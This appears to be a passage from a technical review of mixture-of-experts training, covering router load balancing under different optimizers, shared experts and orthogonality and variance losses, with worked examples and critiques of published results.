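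The smaller model had 55 million active parameters and trained on one billion tokens of educational web text. Each of its seven expert layers had one shared expert and 32 routed experts, four of which were active for each token. The router used a sigmoid, and $u$ was 0.001. Hernanz ran each comparison with three random seeds and gave both optimizers the same starting weights and batches for each seed.

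Biases can even out the load whatever scores the router assigns, so an even load reveals little about how much the biases are correcting. Hernanz therefore measured each layer's span, its highest bias minus its lowest. In the first expert layer, the average span rose from 0.084 with AdamW to 0.194 with Muon, whereas in the other six layers it changed by only about 0.02. The first-layer rise also appeared at all nine seeds of three later experiments.

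The imbalance was most severe just after the learning rate reached its peak at step 500. In a second set of runs, the first layer's busiest expert averaged 4.06 times the even share during this period with Muon and 1.14 times with AdamW, out of a possible 8. Muon still gave a lower validation loss than AdamW, 3.175 against 3.253.

The overload arose because the vectors entering the first layer's router pointed in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.4 with Muon and 0.07 with AdamW. If $m$ is the mean of these vectors, the logit for expert $i$ splits into two parts:

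$$e_i \cdot u = e_i \cdot m + e_i \cdot (u - m)$$

Here $u$ is the token's vector, not the bias step. The first part is the same for every token, so it can give the same experts the highest logits for all tokens. Suppose two tokens have vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the router's vectors are (0.5, 0.2) for expert A and (0.1, 0.3) for expert B. The first token's logits are 1.2 for A and 0.5 for B, and the second's are 0.8 and −0.1, so both tokens go to A. Subtracting the mean vector, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first token's logits are now 0.2 and 0.3, and the second's are −0.2 and −0.3, so the first token goes to B and the second to A.

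Biases could also separate these two tokens, but with sigmoid scores and a step of 0.001 this would take more than 70 updates. The shared preference was much stronger in the Muon runs. The difference between the experts' highest and lowest mean scores peaked at 0.64 to 0.99, between steps 490 and 720. A bias difference of 0.8 takes at least 400 steps to build up, and the bias span peaked 200 to 290 steps after the score difference did.

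To test this explanation, Hernanz repeated the first 3,000 steps of three Muon runs, this time subtracting the batch mean from the first router's input. The experts still received the original vectors. The busiest expert's early load fell from 3.30–4.66 times the even share to 1.11–1.16 times, and the model's loss changed by at most 0.0012. Because the runs were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the shared direction caused the overload in these runs. But subtracting a batch mean makes each token's routing depend on the rest of the batch, so Hernanz suggests using a running mean in practice.

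Hernanz also tested other changes, and the table shows how far Muon exceeded AdamW in the first layer before and after each one. Overload is the busiest expert's early load as a multiple of the even share.

| Change | Extra span | Extra overload |
|---|---|---|
| Half the learning rate for Muon | 0.103 → 0.024 | 2.93 → 0.59 |
| Bias step of 0.004 instead of 0.001 | 0.075 → 0.040 | 2.84 → 0.54 |
| Sequence-level balancing loss with weight 0.0001 | 0.103 → 0.081 | 2.93 → 1.67 |
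| Router trained with AdamW, most other matrices with Muon | 0.103 → 0.080 | 2.93 → 5.50 |

Halving the learning rate also lowered the validation loss slightly at every seed, so the original rate was probably too high for runs of this length. The faster bias step worked as expected from the simulation. Moving only the router to AdamW, as some developers do, made the overload worse.

The imbalance lasted longer in a model with 108 million active parameters trained on three billion tokens. When this model was trained with Muon, its busiest first-layer expert still received 2.2 to 2.8 times the even share over the last 10,000 steps. In repeated runs of this model at one seed, the first layer's scores fell towards zero early in training, and the biases determined most of the choices between experts. A bias is the same for every token, so it cannot match an expert to a token's content.

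The overload did not measurably reduce prediction quality, but these models had no capacity limit. A limit would have made many tokens skip their experts. Hernanz measured assignment specialization by comparing how web text, mathematics, code and Wikipedia articles were spread over the experts. The measure is zero when all four are spread in the same proportions, and it rose from 0.105 with AdamW to 0.118 with Muon. Both values are averages over all layers, so they do not show how specialization changed in the first layer.

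The cause is only partly clear. Using Muon only for the routed experts gave an even larger span, 0.409, although the router's inputs were much less similar, so a shared direction is not the only cause of a large span. The models were also tiny. Hernanz cites a report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large NVIDIA model trained with AdamW, in which the busiest expert of the first expert layer reached about 12 times its even share. Early layers may therefore be hard to balance with either optimizer.

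### Hundreds of experts

A step of 0.001 may be too large when a layer has many experts. Li and colleagues used this step with up to 1,024 experts in the comparison of balancing settings described earlier. No setting was clearly best with 128 experts or fewer, but with more experts the bias made predictions worse. According to a figure caption, this happened at 512 experts and above.

They suggest that the adjustments become too coarse. This is plausible if the scores come from a softmax, because the average score across $N$ experts is then $1/N$. With 64 experts, the average is 0.016, or 16 times the step of 0.001. With 1,024 experts, it is slightly below 0.001, so one update changes a bias by more than the average score. The problem is smaller for the selected experts, whose scores are above average, and sigmoid scores do not shrink as the number of experts grows. More experts also leave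 fewer tokens for each, so random variation in the counts more often reverses the direction of an update.

The explanation is untested because Li and colleagues did not try a smaller nonzero step. They tracked validation loss and load in these runs, but not specialization.

### Changing the update rule

A proportional step makes large corrections when the load is far from even and small ones near balance. In the simulation with fixed scores, moving each bias by 0.0001 per token of error would halve the imbalance at each update, so expert 1 would receive 750, 625 and then about 563 tokens. At 0.0005 per token, however, each correction would be 2.5 times what is needed, and the load would swing from one extreme to the other. Clipping, which limits the largest change per update, prevents such jumps while keeping the small corrections near balance.

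The sign rule also lets the average bias drift. If one of four experts is overloaded and the other three are underloaded, an update lowers one bias by $u$ and raises three by $u$, so the sum grows by $2u$. Han and Zhong observed this upward drift in their models. The drift does not affect selection, and subtracting the mean bias after each update removes it. A proportional step causes no drift because the load gaps add up to zero.

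Some developers of large models have changed the rule for similar reasons. According to Hernanz, the Kimi K3 report states that a fixed step adapts slowly or oscillates, and the developers of Trinity Large suspected oscillation near balance. Trinity Large's developers changed several other things at the same time without testing them separately, so their results do not show how much the new step helped.

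### Strengthening weak experts

Even when the update converges, equal load does not guarantee that every expert is competent. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* argues that routers inevitably send some tokens to unsuitable experts, and that these mistakes do less harm if the experts are competent. The method gives experts with high losses more weight in training. It also keeps the ordinary balancing loss, with a weight of 0.001.

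For each token $t$ and selected expert $i$, the method computes a credit $a_{t,i}$, the gate value times the length of the expert's output vector. Multiplying this credit by the token's loss $\ell_t$ and averaging over the batch gives the loss attributed to the expert:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} a_{t,i}\,\ell_t$$

The sum covers only the tokens that use expert $i$. The system keeps a moving average $\hat R_i$ of this value and updates a weight $w_i$ for each expert:

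$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}(w + \eta \hat R)$$

It then trains the model on the sum of $w_i R_i$ over all experts and layers. If two experts start with weights of 0.5 and have attributed losses of 2 and 1, a step of $\eta = 0.1$ changes the weights to 0.525 and 0.475. If the losses stay constant, the weights settle near 0.55 and 0.45.

The formula divides by all $T$ tokens, so an expert can have a high attributed loss just because it receives many of them. If every credit is 1, an expert with 90% of the tokens and an average loss of 2 has an attributed loss of 1.8. Another with 10% of the tokens and an average loss of 4 has an attributed loss of only 0.4, although it performs worse. The method can therefore find the weak experts only when the load is fairly even.

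The researchers compared it with the balancing loss alone and with bias balancing. The smaller model had 746 million parameters and trained on 33.5 billion tokens, and the larger had 10.3 billion parameters and trained on 67 billion tokens. The table gives the average percentage score over seven tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge:

| Method | 746 million | 10.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
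| Balancing loss | 54.03 | 66.25 |
| Bias balancing, $u = 0.001$ | 50.84 | not reported |
| Bias balancing, $u = 0.01$ | 50.55 | 64.31 |
| Robust training | 54.44 to 55.23 | 67.67 |

Bias balancing did worse than the balancing loss at both sizes, unlike in DeepSeek's comparisons. The larger model used only a step of 0.01, which had made the biases fluctuate in the 2024 tests, and the researchers tuned it with a larger batch size. They also describe adding the bias to the logit rather than to the score, which changes the effect of a given step size. The result shows that bias balancing can do badly in a particular setup, but not that it is generally worse.

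It is also unclear whether the gains of robust training come from strengthening weak experts. The range in the table covers four values of $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the scores show no consistent trend across them. At the lowest value, even a difference of 100 between two attributed losses would change the experts' relative weights by only about 1%, yet the model scored 54.91. Much of the gain may come from weighting token losses by gate value and output length, and some may be due to chance.

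This study did measure specialization, and found greater mutual information between domains and experts, which indicates stronger assignment specialization. It also found 4.3% less excess loss when tokens were forced to experts with middling scores. That makes the model more reliable when the router errs, but it suggests that the experts became better substitutes for each other, and so perhaps less functionally specialized.

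## Shared experts that take over common knowledge

Most of the methods described so far change how training balances the experts. DeepSeekMoE, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the layer itself. It uses smaller experts and sends every token through one or more of them, called shared experts, without a routing decision. The shared experts are meant to hold what all tokens need, so that the routed experts can specialize.

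### Mixed knowledge and repeated knowledge

Layers at the time often had 8 or 16 large experts, and each token used one or two. Dai and colleagues saw two obstacles to specialization here. The first, which they call knowledge hybridity, is that one expert holds unrelated kinds of knowledge. With so few experts, each receives many kinds of token and has to fit what it learns about all of them into the same parameters. In the earlier example with four unequal types of token, the expert that had to learn two types had this problem.

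The second obstacle is knowledge redundancy, where several experts learn the same thing. Tokens from a contract and a novel may go to different experts, but both experts need basic English grammar to process them. Each therefore learns it separately, and the copies take up parameters that could hold something else.

### Splitting experts and sharing some of them

DeepSeekMoE splits each expert into $m$ smaller ones to reduce mixing. Each expert is a feed-forward network that expands the token's vector into a longer inner vector and then shrinks it, so cutting the inner length to $1/m$ also cuts the parameters and computation to about $1/m$. A layer with $N$ experts, $K$ of them active per token, becomes one with $mN$ small experts, $mK$ of them active, with the same total parameters and computation.

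To reduce repetition, the design makes $K_s$ of the small experts shared. They count towards the same budget, so the router chooses only $mK - K_s$ of the remaining $mN - K_s$ experts. The output of the layer is

$$h = u + \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} \mathrm{FFN}_i(u) + \sum_{i=K_s+1}^{mN} g_i\, \mathrm{FFN}_i(u)$$

The gate values $g_i$ work as before, but shared experts have none, so their outputs count in full.

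The table shows how both changes affect one layer, with $N = 16$, $K = 2$, $m = 4$ and $K_s = 1$. Sizes are in units of one original expert.

| Layer | Active experts | Total size | Active size | Possible selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large experts | 2 of 16 | 16 | 2 | 120 |
| Small experts | 8 of 64 | 16 | 2 | 4,426,165,368 |
| Small experts, one shared | 1 shared, 7 of 63 routed | 16 | 2 | 553,270,671 |

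Dai and colleagues argue that increasing the number of possible selections of experts from 120 to about 4.4 billion lets the model combine knowledge more precisely. Sharing one expert then removes seven eighths of those selections, because any given expert belongs to only one eighth of the possible sets of eight.

They credit the first version of the shared expert to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and others, who had introduced it for engineering reasons.

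### How a shared expert could ease the conflict with balancing

Suppose every token needs a certain piece of knowledge in one layer. If the load is even and each token uses $k$ of $N$ routed experts, each expert processes a fraction $k/N$ of the tokens, so at least $N/k$ experts must hold a copy of that knowledge for every token to reach it. That is at least eight copies with 2 of 16 experts or 8 of 64, and at least 32 with 8 of 256, as in DeepSeek-V3.

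Without load balancing, the router could avoid these copies of common knowledge by sending every token to the one expert that holds it, along with $k-1$ others. If the router picks 8 of 64 experts for each token, that expert would have eight times the even load, so a balancing loss or a bias would move most of its tokens to other experts. DeepSeekMoE's balancing loss covers only the routed experts, so a shared expert can process every token without penalty, and one copy of the knowledge is enough.

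A small example shows what the routed experts might gain from a shared expert. As in the first section, each token is a number, positive for code and negative for prose. Ignoring gate values, suppose the layer should add 5 times the number for code and 1 times the number for prose. Without a shared expert, expert A has to multiply by 5 and expert B by 1. If a shared expert multiplies every token by 2, A only has to multiply by 3 and B by −1. Experts in a real layer have limited capacity, so moving the common part to a shared expert would leave each routed expert more room for what its own tokens need.

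This account is a hypothesis. Common knowledge could instead be stored in the Transformer's attention layers, which also process every token, and then the experts would never have held many copies of it. If the hypothesis is right, adding a shared expert should lower the loss at equal compute and make routed experts harder to substitute for one another. The benefit should also grow when balancing is stricter or $N/k$ is larger, since both increase the need for copies. This last prediction is the most useful because a layer might benefit from an always-active part for reasons unrelated to balance.

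### DeepSeekMoE's own tests

Dai and colleagues first tested the design in models with about two billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They used a balancing loss with a weight of 0.01 to prevent collapse. The main baseline followed GShard and sent each token to 2 of 16 large experts. The table lists each model's computation in trillions of operations per 2,000 tokens, its loss on the Pile, and its percentage score on the factual test TriviaQA.

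| Model | Active experts | Computation | Pile loss | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | one standard network | 2.9 | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| GShard | 2 of 16 | 4.3 | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| GShard, experts 1.5 times as large | 2 of 16 | 5.8 | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared, 7 of 63 routed | 4.3 | 1.808 | 16.6 |
| All experts always active | 16 of 16 | 24.6 | 1.806 | 16.5 |

DeepSeekMoE matched the larger GShard model's loss with about a quarter less computation. It also performed nearly as well as a model that applied 16 full-size networks to every token. Dai and colleagues regard that model's performance as the upper bound for a mixture of this size, but this is doubtful because a layer that always uses every network cannot skip one that does not suit a token.

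DeepSeekMoE tested the effects of sharing experts and splitting them into smaller ones by changing the GShard model one step at a time, keeping its size and compute constant. Making one of the 16 experts shared, so that the router chose one of the other 15, improved most test scores. Splitting the experts to give 32 and then 64 in total, with one still shared, brought further improvement each time. With 64 experts in total, the number shared had little effect on the loss, which was 1.808 with one shared expert, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four.

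The sequence lacks an important comparison with a model that uses 8 of 64 small experts and shares none. It shows that sharing helped when experts were large, but not whether sharing still helps after they are split. Splitting might solve part of the problem that sharing addresses.

In one of two further tests of what the experts had learned, the researchers barred a given share of the highest-scoring routed experts for each token and let the router choose from the rest. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more than that of the larger GShard model, although both had started at 1.808. So the next-best experts were worse substitutes in DeepSeekMoE, which is evidence of functional specialization. But DeepSeekMoE had both smaller experts and a shared one, and either could have caused the difference. The gate values may also have contributed. If a model's scores are sharply peaked, the substitutes receive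 small gate values, and the loss can rise even if their outputs would have been good replacements.

In the other test, they disabled the shared expert and let the router select one more routed expert. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, an 83% increase in perplexity, and was higher than that of the small dense model in the table. Dai and colleagues conclude that the shared expert holds essential knowledge that the routed experts lack.

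The test shows that the trained model depended on its shared expert. But the replacement expert could contribute very little, because its weight was the eighth-highest of scores that sum to 1, and so at most 1/8, while the shared expert's output had a weight of 1. The other experts had also never been trained without the shared expert. A model trained from the start without one could have spread the same knowledge over its routed experts, so the test does not show that sharing made the model better.

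Dai and colleagues trained another model from scratch with one shared expert and only 3 of 63 routed experts active per token. It outperformed GShard while using half as many active expert parameters. This model also combined the two remedies.

### Later evidence on smaller experts

Other researchers have confirmed that splitting experts helps, up to a point. While developing OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues kept size and computation constant and compared models that activated 1 of 8, 4 of 32 and 8 of 64 experts. The first split improved scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by around 10%. The second added only 1% to 2%, although it raised the number of possible selections from 35,960 to about 4.4 billion, so the number of selections is a poor guide to quality.

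It is less clear how far to split experts. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula to the losses of 446 models and found that about seven active experts, including shared ones, was best at every model size. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li and colleagues), which covered more than 2,000 training runs, found instead that the best number grows with the model, from two to four at 50 million active parameters to at least eight at 300 million.

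Li and colleagues also split an ordinary feed-forward network into up to eight parts that were all active for every token. This made predictions worse, with or without learned weights for the parts. Smaller experts therefore seem to help because the router can choose among them, which fits Dai and colleagues' explanation.

Load balance also affects the best expert size. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Greater Leverage* that loss first falls and then rises as experts get smaller, and that the best size is larger when balance is poor.

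### Shared experts at equal compute

Muennighoff and colleagues compared models with and without a shared expert at the same total size and compute, which the DeepSeekMoE sequence did not do. Their experts were twice as large as the smallest in that sequence. One model used 4 of 32 routed experts, and the other used one shared expert and 3 of 31 routed experts. They performed similarly, but the model with the shared expert did slightly worse.

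They attribute this to lost flexibility, since sharing cut the number of possible expert selections from 35,960 to 4,495. This explanation is weak, because sharing one of GShard's 16 experts cut the selections by the same proportion, from 120 to 15, and that model improved.

The result still counts against the hypothesis about balancing. When each token uses 4 of 32 experts and the load is even, knowledge that every token needs would have to be stored in at least eight experts, but avoiding those copies brought no visible gain. Muennighoff and colleagues see merit in experts that many or all tokens use, but they would prefer the router to learn which experts those should be, and a balancing loss hinders this.

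Two large studies from 2025 support using shared experts. Tian and colleagues, at Ant Group, trained more than 300 models and varied the shared fraction of the active experts from 0% to 83%, keeping total size and computation per token fixed. A few shared experts usually worked better than none, but performance worsened again with many. The best fraction was about 17% for training budgets up to $10^{20}$ operations and about 8%, or one active expert in twelve, for larger ones. They recommend a single shared expert for large models, but say this choice matters less than the share of experts active per token. Because the best fraction fell as the budget grew, their results don't show whether a shared expert still helps at much larger budgets.

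Zhao and colleagues, at Tencent, go further, reporting that models with shared experts do significantly better than models without and calling the shared expert essential. According to their formula, the loss is lowest when about 31% of active experts are shared, but any fraction from 13% to 31% comes within 0.001 of that minimum in most common designs.

Their formula implies a small benefit from shared experts. It is a parabola in the shared fraction $S$, so the excess loss is proportional to the squared distance from the best value, $S = 0.31$. That squared distance is $0.18^2 = 0.032$ at $S = 0.13$ and $0.31^2 = 0.096$ at $S = 0$, three times as much. If the excess loss is below 0.001 at 13%, it is therefore below 0.003 with no shared expert. That is about 0.3% in perplexity, compared with the 1.4% to 3.0% that Qiu and colleagues gained by widening the balancing scope. But a parabola cannot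 represent a sudden jump between zero shared experts and one, so the measured gap may be larger than the formula suggests.

In 2026 Li and colleagues found no benefit from shared experts. They gave shared experts an eighth, a quarter or half of the active expert parameters, and used fewer routed experts to keep the computation equal. In every configuration, the loss was about the same as or slightly higher than without a shared expert. Runs with five random seeds gave nearly identical losses, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a consistent gain.

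They suggest that Tian and colleagues got a different result because they varied one design choice at a time and tied the size of experts to their number. They also suspect that the formula by Zhao and colleagues, which has many adjustable constants, overfits a narrow range of models. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The size of the shared expert cannot explain the disagreement, because a quarter of the active parameters is well within the range that Zhao and colleagues recommend.

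Training length might explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues used short runs, while Tian and colleagues trained each model on more than three times the compute-optimal amount of data. A shared expert might become useful only later in training, once the routed experts have learned enough for their limited capacity to matter. However, Muennighoff and colleagues saw no benefit in a model with more active parameters than any in the main experiments by Li and colleagues.

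In all these comparisons, adding a shared expert had little effect once the experts were small. DeepSeekMoE's large advantage over GShard therefore probably came mostly from splitting the experts into smaller ones.

### Choices in open models

Open models from 2024 and 2025 differ on whether to use a shared expert. DeepSeek kept the design in DeepSeek-V2, and Tencent used a shared expert in Hunyuan-Large to capture general knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 each use one shared expert and eight routed experts per token.

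OLMoE has no shared expert because of the comparison described above. According to the survey by Li, Qwen3-235B-A22B has none either and relies on global balance instead.

Global balance can do only part of what a shared expert is supposed to do. It lets a few experts handle most of the mathematics, so knowledge common to mathematical texts needs fewer copies. But each of Qwen3's 128 experts still receives an equal share of the tokens over the whole batch. With eight experts per token, each expert processes an average of one token in 16, so knowledge that every token needs would still require at least 16 copies.

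Developers may also keep a shared expert for speed. Each device can compute it while the vectors for the routed experts are still traveling between devices. According to Li, DeepSeek-V2 overlaps this computation with the communication. A model's use of a shared expert is therefore not evidence that its developers found better specialization.

### What a lower loss leaves open

A shared expert can lower the loss without making the routed experts more specialized. It learns from every token, whereas a routed expert learns from only one token in eight if each token is routed to 8 of 64 experts and the load is even. The shared expert also gives each token some useful processing early in training, when the router still chooses experts poorly.

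In DeepSeekMoE, the shared expert has an additional advantage because its output is not multiplied by a gate value. At the start of training, the 63 routing scores are nearly equal, so the gate values of the seven selected experts sum to about $7/63$, or one ninth. The shared expert's output has a weight of 1, nine times their combined weight. Part of any gain from the shared expert could come from this larger weight, regardless of what the experts learn.

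In the small model with code and prose, the task loss does not determine how much the shared expert learns. The shared expert multiplied by 2, A by 3 and B by −1. But the shared expert could multiply by any number $c$, with A multiplying by $5 - c$ and B by $1 - c$, and the layer's output, and therefore the task loss, would be the same. With $c = 2$, the routed experts' outputs point in opposite directions for the same token. With $c = 0$, they point in the same direction and the shared expert does nothing. Limited capacity favors moving common knowledge into the shared expert, but no term in the loss requires it.

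The same example shows that different measures of specialization can give different results. Sending a code token to B instead of A changes the layer's output from 5 times the token to 1 times the token, whatever the value of $c$. A test that swaps experts would therefore show no change in specialization as $c$ varies, while comparing the directions of the experts' outputs would show a large change.

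The later comparisons by Muennighoff, Zhao, Tian, Li and their colleagues judged shared experts by loss or test scores. They did not compare what the routed experts did with and without a shared expert, so their results cannot rule out a change in specialization either. A shared expert could make the routed experts more distinct while the reduced flexibility cancels the benefit.

A more direct experiment would train models with and without a shared expert under both weak and strong balancing, at equal size and computation. The shared expert's benefit should be larger under strong balancing if it helps by removing copies of common knowledge that balancing would otherwise force, and similar in both cases if it helps mainly because it is always active. Sending tokens to the wrong routed experts would then show whether those experts had also become harder to replace. Li and colleagues varied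 the balancing settings in models with a shared expert and released their data, so the loss comparison may need no new training.

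## Orthogonality and variance losses

A shared expert leaves it to the task loss whether the routed experts come to compute different things. Guo and colleagues, whose account of how balancing blurs experts appeared earlier, add two terms to the training loss that push for specialization directly. The orthogonality loss $L_o$ penalizes experts whose outputs for the same token overlap, and the variance loss $L_v$ favors routing scores that differ from token to token. The balancing loss stays in place, so training minimizes

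$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{bal}} + \beta L_o + \gamma L_v$$

### A penalty on overlapping outputs

Suppose two selected experts compute the vectors $a$ and $b$ for a token, before the layer multiplies them by their gate values. The projection of $a$ onto $b$ is the part of $a$ that lies along $b$:

$$\mathrm{proj}_b(a) = \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b$$

The projection is zero when the vectors are at right angles. The orthogonality loss sums these projections over every token and every ordered pair of experts selected for it. The main formula adds the projections as vectors, but a training loss must be a single number, so the examples below add their squared lengths, as an appendix suggests.

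For example, the vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. The projection of $b$ onto $a$ is $(0.6, 0)$, which has squared length 0.36. The projection of $a$ onto $b$ is $(0.36, 0.48)$, which also has squared length 0.36, so the pair adds 0.72 to the loss.

The loss compares experts only when they process the same token, so it is always zero if each token uses one expert. In the earlier example with code and prose, experts A and B both multiplied by 3, but the loss would still be zero because no token went to both. The loss depends only on the outputs of experts that the router has already selected, so any effect on which tokens they receive must be indirect, although Guo and colleagues describe it as encouraging experts to process distinct types of token.

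Orthogonality is also an imperfect measure of whether experts compute different functions. Outputs of $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ receive the same penalty as two identical outputs, although the experts do opposite things. Two experts' outputs can also become orthogonal without improving the layer's output. If both experts compute $(1, 0)$ and each has a gate value of 0.5, their weighted sum is $(1, 0)$. Experts that compute $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ give the same sum with no orthogonality penalty, though they are harder to replace because their second entries cancel only when both are active.

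### Shorter outputs also cost less

Halving both outputs in the first example gives $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$. The angle between them is the same, but each projection now costs 0.09 instead of 0.36. In general, if $\theta$ is the angle, a pair costs

$$(|a|^2 + |b|^2)\cos^2\theta$$

Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the outputs closer to orthogonal or by shrinking them. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues point out in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that the loss has a trivial minimum where all outputs are zero.

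Training is unlikely to shrink expert outputs to zero, because experts that output nothing cannot reduce the task loss. But shortening every output by 10% lowers the orthogonality loss by 19% without changing the outputs' directions, so some shortening may lower the total loss.

Shortening the outputs may even be harmless in a model with a shared expert. In the earlier example, the layer had to multiply code by 5 and prose by 1. If a shared expert multiplied everything by 3, the routed experts would only need to multiply by 2 and −2. None of the six metrics that Guo and colleagues report measures output length, so it is unclear how much shortening occurred.

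Dividing each expert output by its own length would make the loss depend only on the angle between outputs, so shortening them would no longer reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues, who work on image classification, instead rescale each expert's outputs over a whole batch, which also prevents shortening from reducing the loss. They describe their loss as minimizing the cosine similarity between expert outputs, but the printed formula measures something else. With a single token in the batch, for example, it has the same value at every angle.

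### Scores that differ between tokens

The variance loss acts on the router. If $s_{t,i}$ is token $t$'s score for expert $i$ and $\bar s_i$ is that expert's mean score over all $T$ tokens, then

$$L_v = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_{t,i} - \bar s_i)^2$$

Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by moving scores away from their expert's mean.

Suppose two tokens have scores of $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$ for two experts, and each token goes to the expert with the higher score. Each expert receives one token and has a mean score of 0.5. Every score is 0.1 from the mean, so $L_v = -0.02$. If the scores become $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, the load and the mean scores do not change, but every score is now 0.4 from the mean, so the variance is 16 times as large and $L_v = -0.32$. Routing can therefore become more decisive without unbalancing the load.

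Giving both tokens scores of $(0.9, 0.1)$ would be just as decisive, but $L_v$ would be zero because no score would differ from its expert's mean. The reason becomes clearer when the sum of squares is split into two parts:

$$\sum_{t,i}(s_{t,i} - \bar s_i)^2 = \sum_{t,i} s_{t,i}^2 \;-\; T\sum_i \bar s_i^2$$

The first term is large when each token's scores are concentrated on a few experts, and the term subtracted from it is small when the mean scores are even across experts.

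The variance loss therefore also supports balance somewhat. Suppose there are four experts and each token has a score of 1 for one of them. The sum is 0.75 per token if the experts have equal shares, 0.70 if the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and zero if one expert receives everything.

### Whether the losses are compatible

Guo and colleagues argue that the new losses do not conflict with balancing. Their first lemma is that some set of scores always gives every expert about the same total while making the scores within some tokens more uneven. To prove it, they start with an even selection in which each token gives all its $k$ experts a score of $1/k$, then shift a little score around a loop of tokens and experts so that no total changes. With two tokens and two experts, a shift of 0.4 turns two sets of $(0.5, 0.5)$ into $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$.

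The proof assumes that such a loop exists, which is always true if each token uses at least two experts and there are at least as many tokens as experts. The lemma concerns variation within each token's scores, whereas the variance loss measures variation across tokens. The split above connects the two, because the variance across tokens also rises when the experts' totals stay fixed and the scores within tokens become more uneven.

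A more serious problem is that the lemma allows the scores to be chosen freely. A real router computes them from each token's vector, so identical tokens get identical scores. Suppose four tokens each use both of two experts, and three of the tokens are identical. For the experts to have equal mean scores, each expert's scores must sum to 2, so the three identical tokens cannot have a score above 0.67 for either expert. When some types of token are more common than others, exact balance in the mean scores can force the router to spread its scores more evenly across experts for the common ones.

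The lemma also shows only that a balanced and decisive state exists, not that training reaches it. On a single token, the two losses can move the logits in opposite directions. In the second section's table of gradients, a token had scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the experts' loads were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The balancing loss lowered the logit for expert 1 and raised the other three. If the mean scores equal the loads, the token's score for expert 1 is 0.3 above that expert's mean, and its other scores are at or below theirs. The variance loss then raises expert 1's logit and lowers the other three. The net effect depends on the weights of the losses and on the rest of the batch.

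The second lemma is meant to show that orthogonal outputs are compatible with balance. It states that the union of two sets of equal size can always be split into two disjoint sets of equal size. This is false for {1, 2} and {2, 3}, whose union has three members. The proof assumes that the original sets are disjoint, which leaves nothing to prove. The lemma also doesn't involve outputs or routing. It doesn't support the conclusion, but the conclusion is still plausible because a few high-dimensional vectors can easily be orthogonal whatever the load.

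Guo and colleagues also contradict themselves about whether the orthogonality loss affects the router. They state that it does not affect the gradient for the router's parameters, then that it does affect those parameters, and later refer to its gradient on the routing scores. In an appendix, they settle on an indirect influence, in which the loss changes the experts and so changes the gradient the router receives from the task loss. This is correct within one layer, because the loss uses expert outputs before the gate values are applied and the selection step passes no gradient. Across layers, the loss also affects routers directly, as with the balancing loss, because an early router changes the vectors that reach later experts.

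The indirect influence is supposed to help the router choose between experts, because the task loss guides the router through the difference between their outputs. In the example above, two outputs of length 1 have a squared distance of 0.8. At a right angle, the squared distance would be 2, so orthogonal outputs should usually give a stronger signal. But if training lowers the orthogonality loss by shortening the outputs, the signal becomes weaker. Halving both outputs in the example cuts the squared distance from 0.8 to 0.2.

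### Fine-tuning three models

Guo and colleagues tested the losses on three open models of about 16 billion parameters each: DeepSeek-MoE-16B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonshot AI's Moonlight-16B-A3B. They fine-tuned each model on data from the same area as the benchmarks used to test it, such as mathematics or code. For this they used LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains small additions to them. They rescaled the two new losses to roughly the size of the balancing loss, then gave all three auxiliary losses a weight of 0.001.

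The 11 benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science and general language tasks. Besides the balancing loss and Loss-Free Balancing, the comparison included GShard and ST-MoE, a Google training recipe intended to make such models more stable. Averaging the 11 percentage scores for each model gives the following results:

| Method | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Moonlight |
|---|---|---|---|
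| Balancing loss | 24.8 | 34.5 | 44.3 |
| Loss-Free Balancing | 26.4 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| GShard | 28.1 | 35.3 | 45.2 |
| ST-MoE | 28.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| With both new losses | 32.9 | 39.5 | 48.7 |

The new losses gave the best average on every model. They beat the balancing loss by 4.4 to 8.1 points and the best alternative by 3.1 to 4.3 points. They also made training slower. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a step took 11.5 seconds, compared with 10.7 for the balancing loss alone and 9.8 for Loss-Free Balancing.

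The second row may not be a fair test of bias balancing. An appendix describes Loss-Free Balancing as adjusting entropy constraints and an activation threshold, but the method Wang and colleagues published adjusts neither.

Several of the paper's headline figures do not match its tables. The abstract claims an improvement of "up to 23.79%" over the balancing loss, and Guo and colleagues repeat this in the official NeurIPS 2025 version. But 23.79% is the average of the 33 relative gains (11 benchmarks on three models), which range from −3% to 123% with a median of 16%. The introduction claims that the method beats all baselines on 92.42% of tasks, but it has the best score in 29 of 33 cases (88%), and no whole number of wins out of 33 gives 92.42%.

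### How weak baselines inflate the gains

The largest relative gain, 123%, is on the mathematics test GSM8K with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which scored 15.7% with the balancing loss and 35.0% with the new losses. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 28.8% under the same limit on answer length, so fine-tuning with the balancing loss nearly halved its score. Relative to the original model, the gain from the new losses is only 22%.

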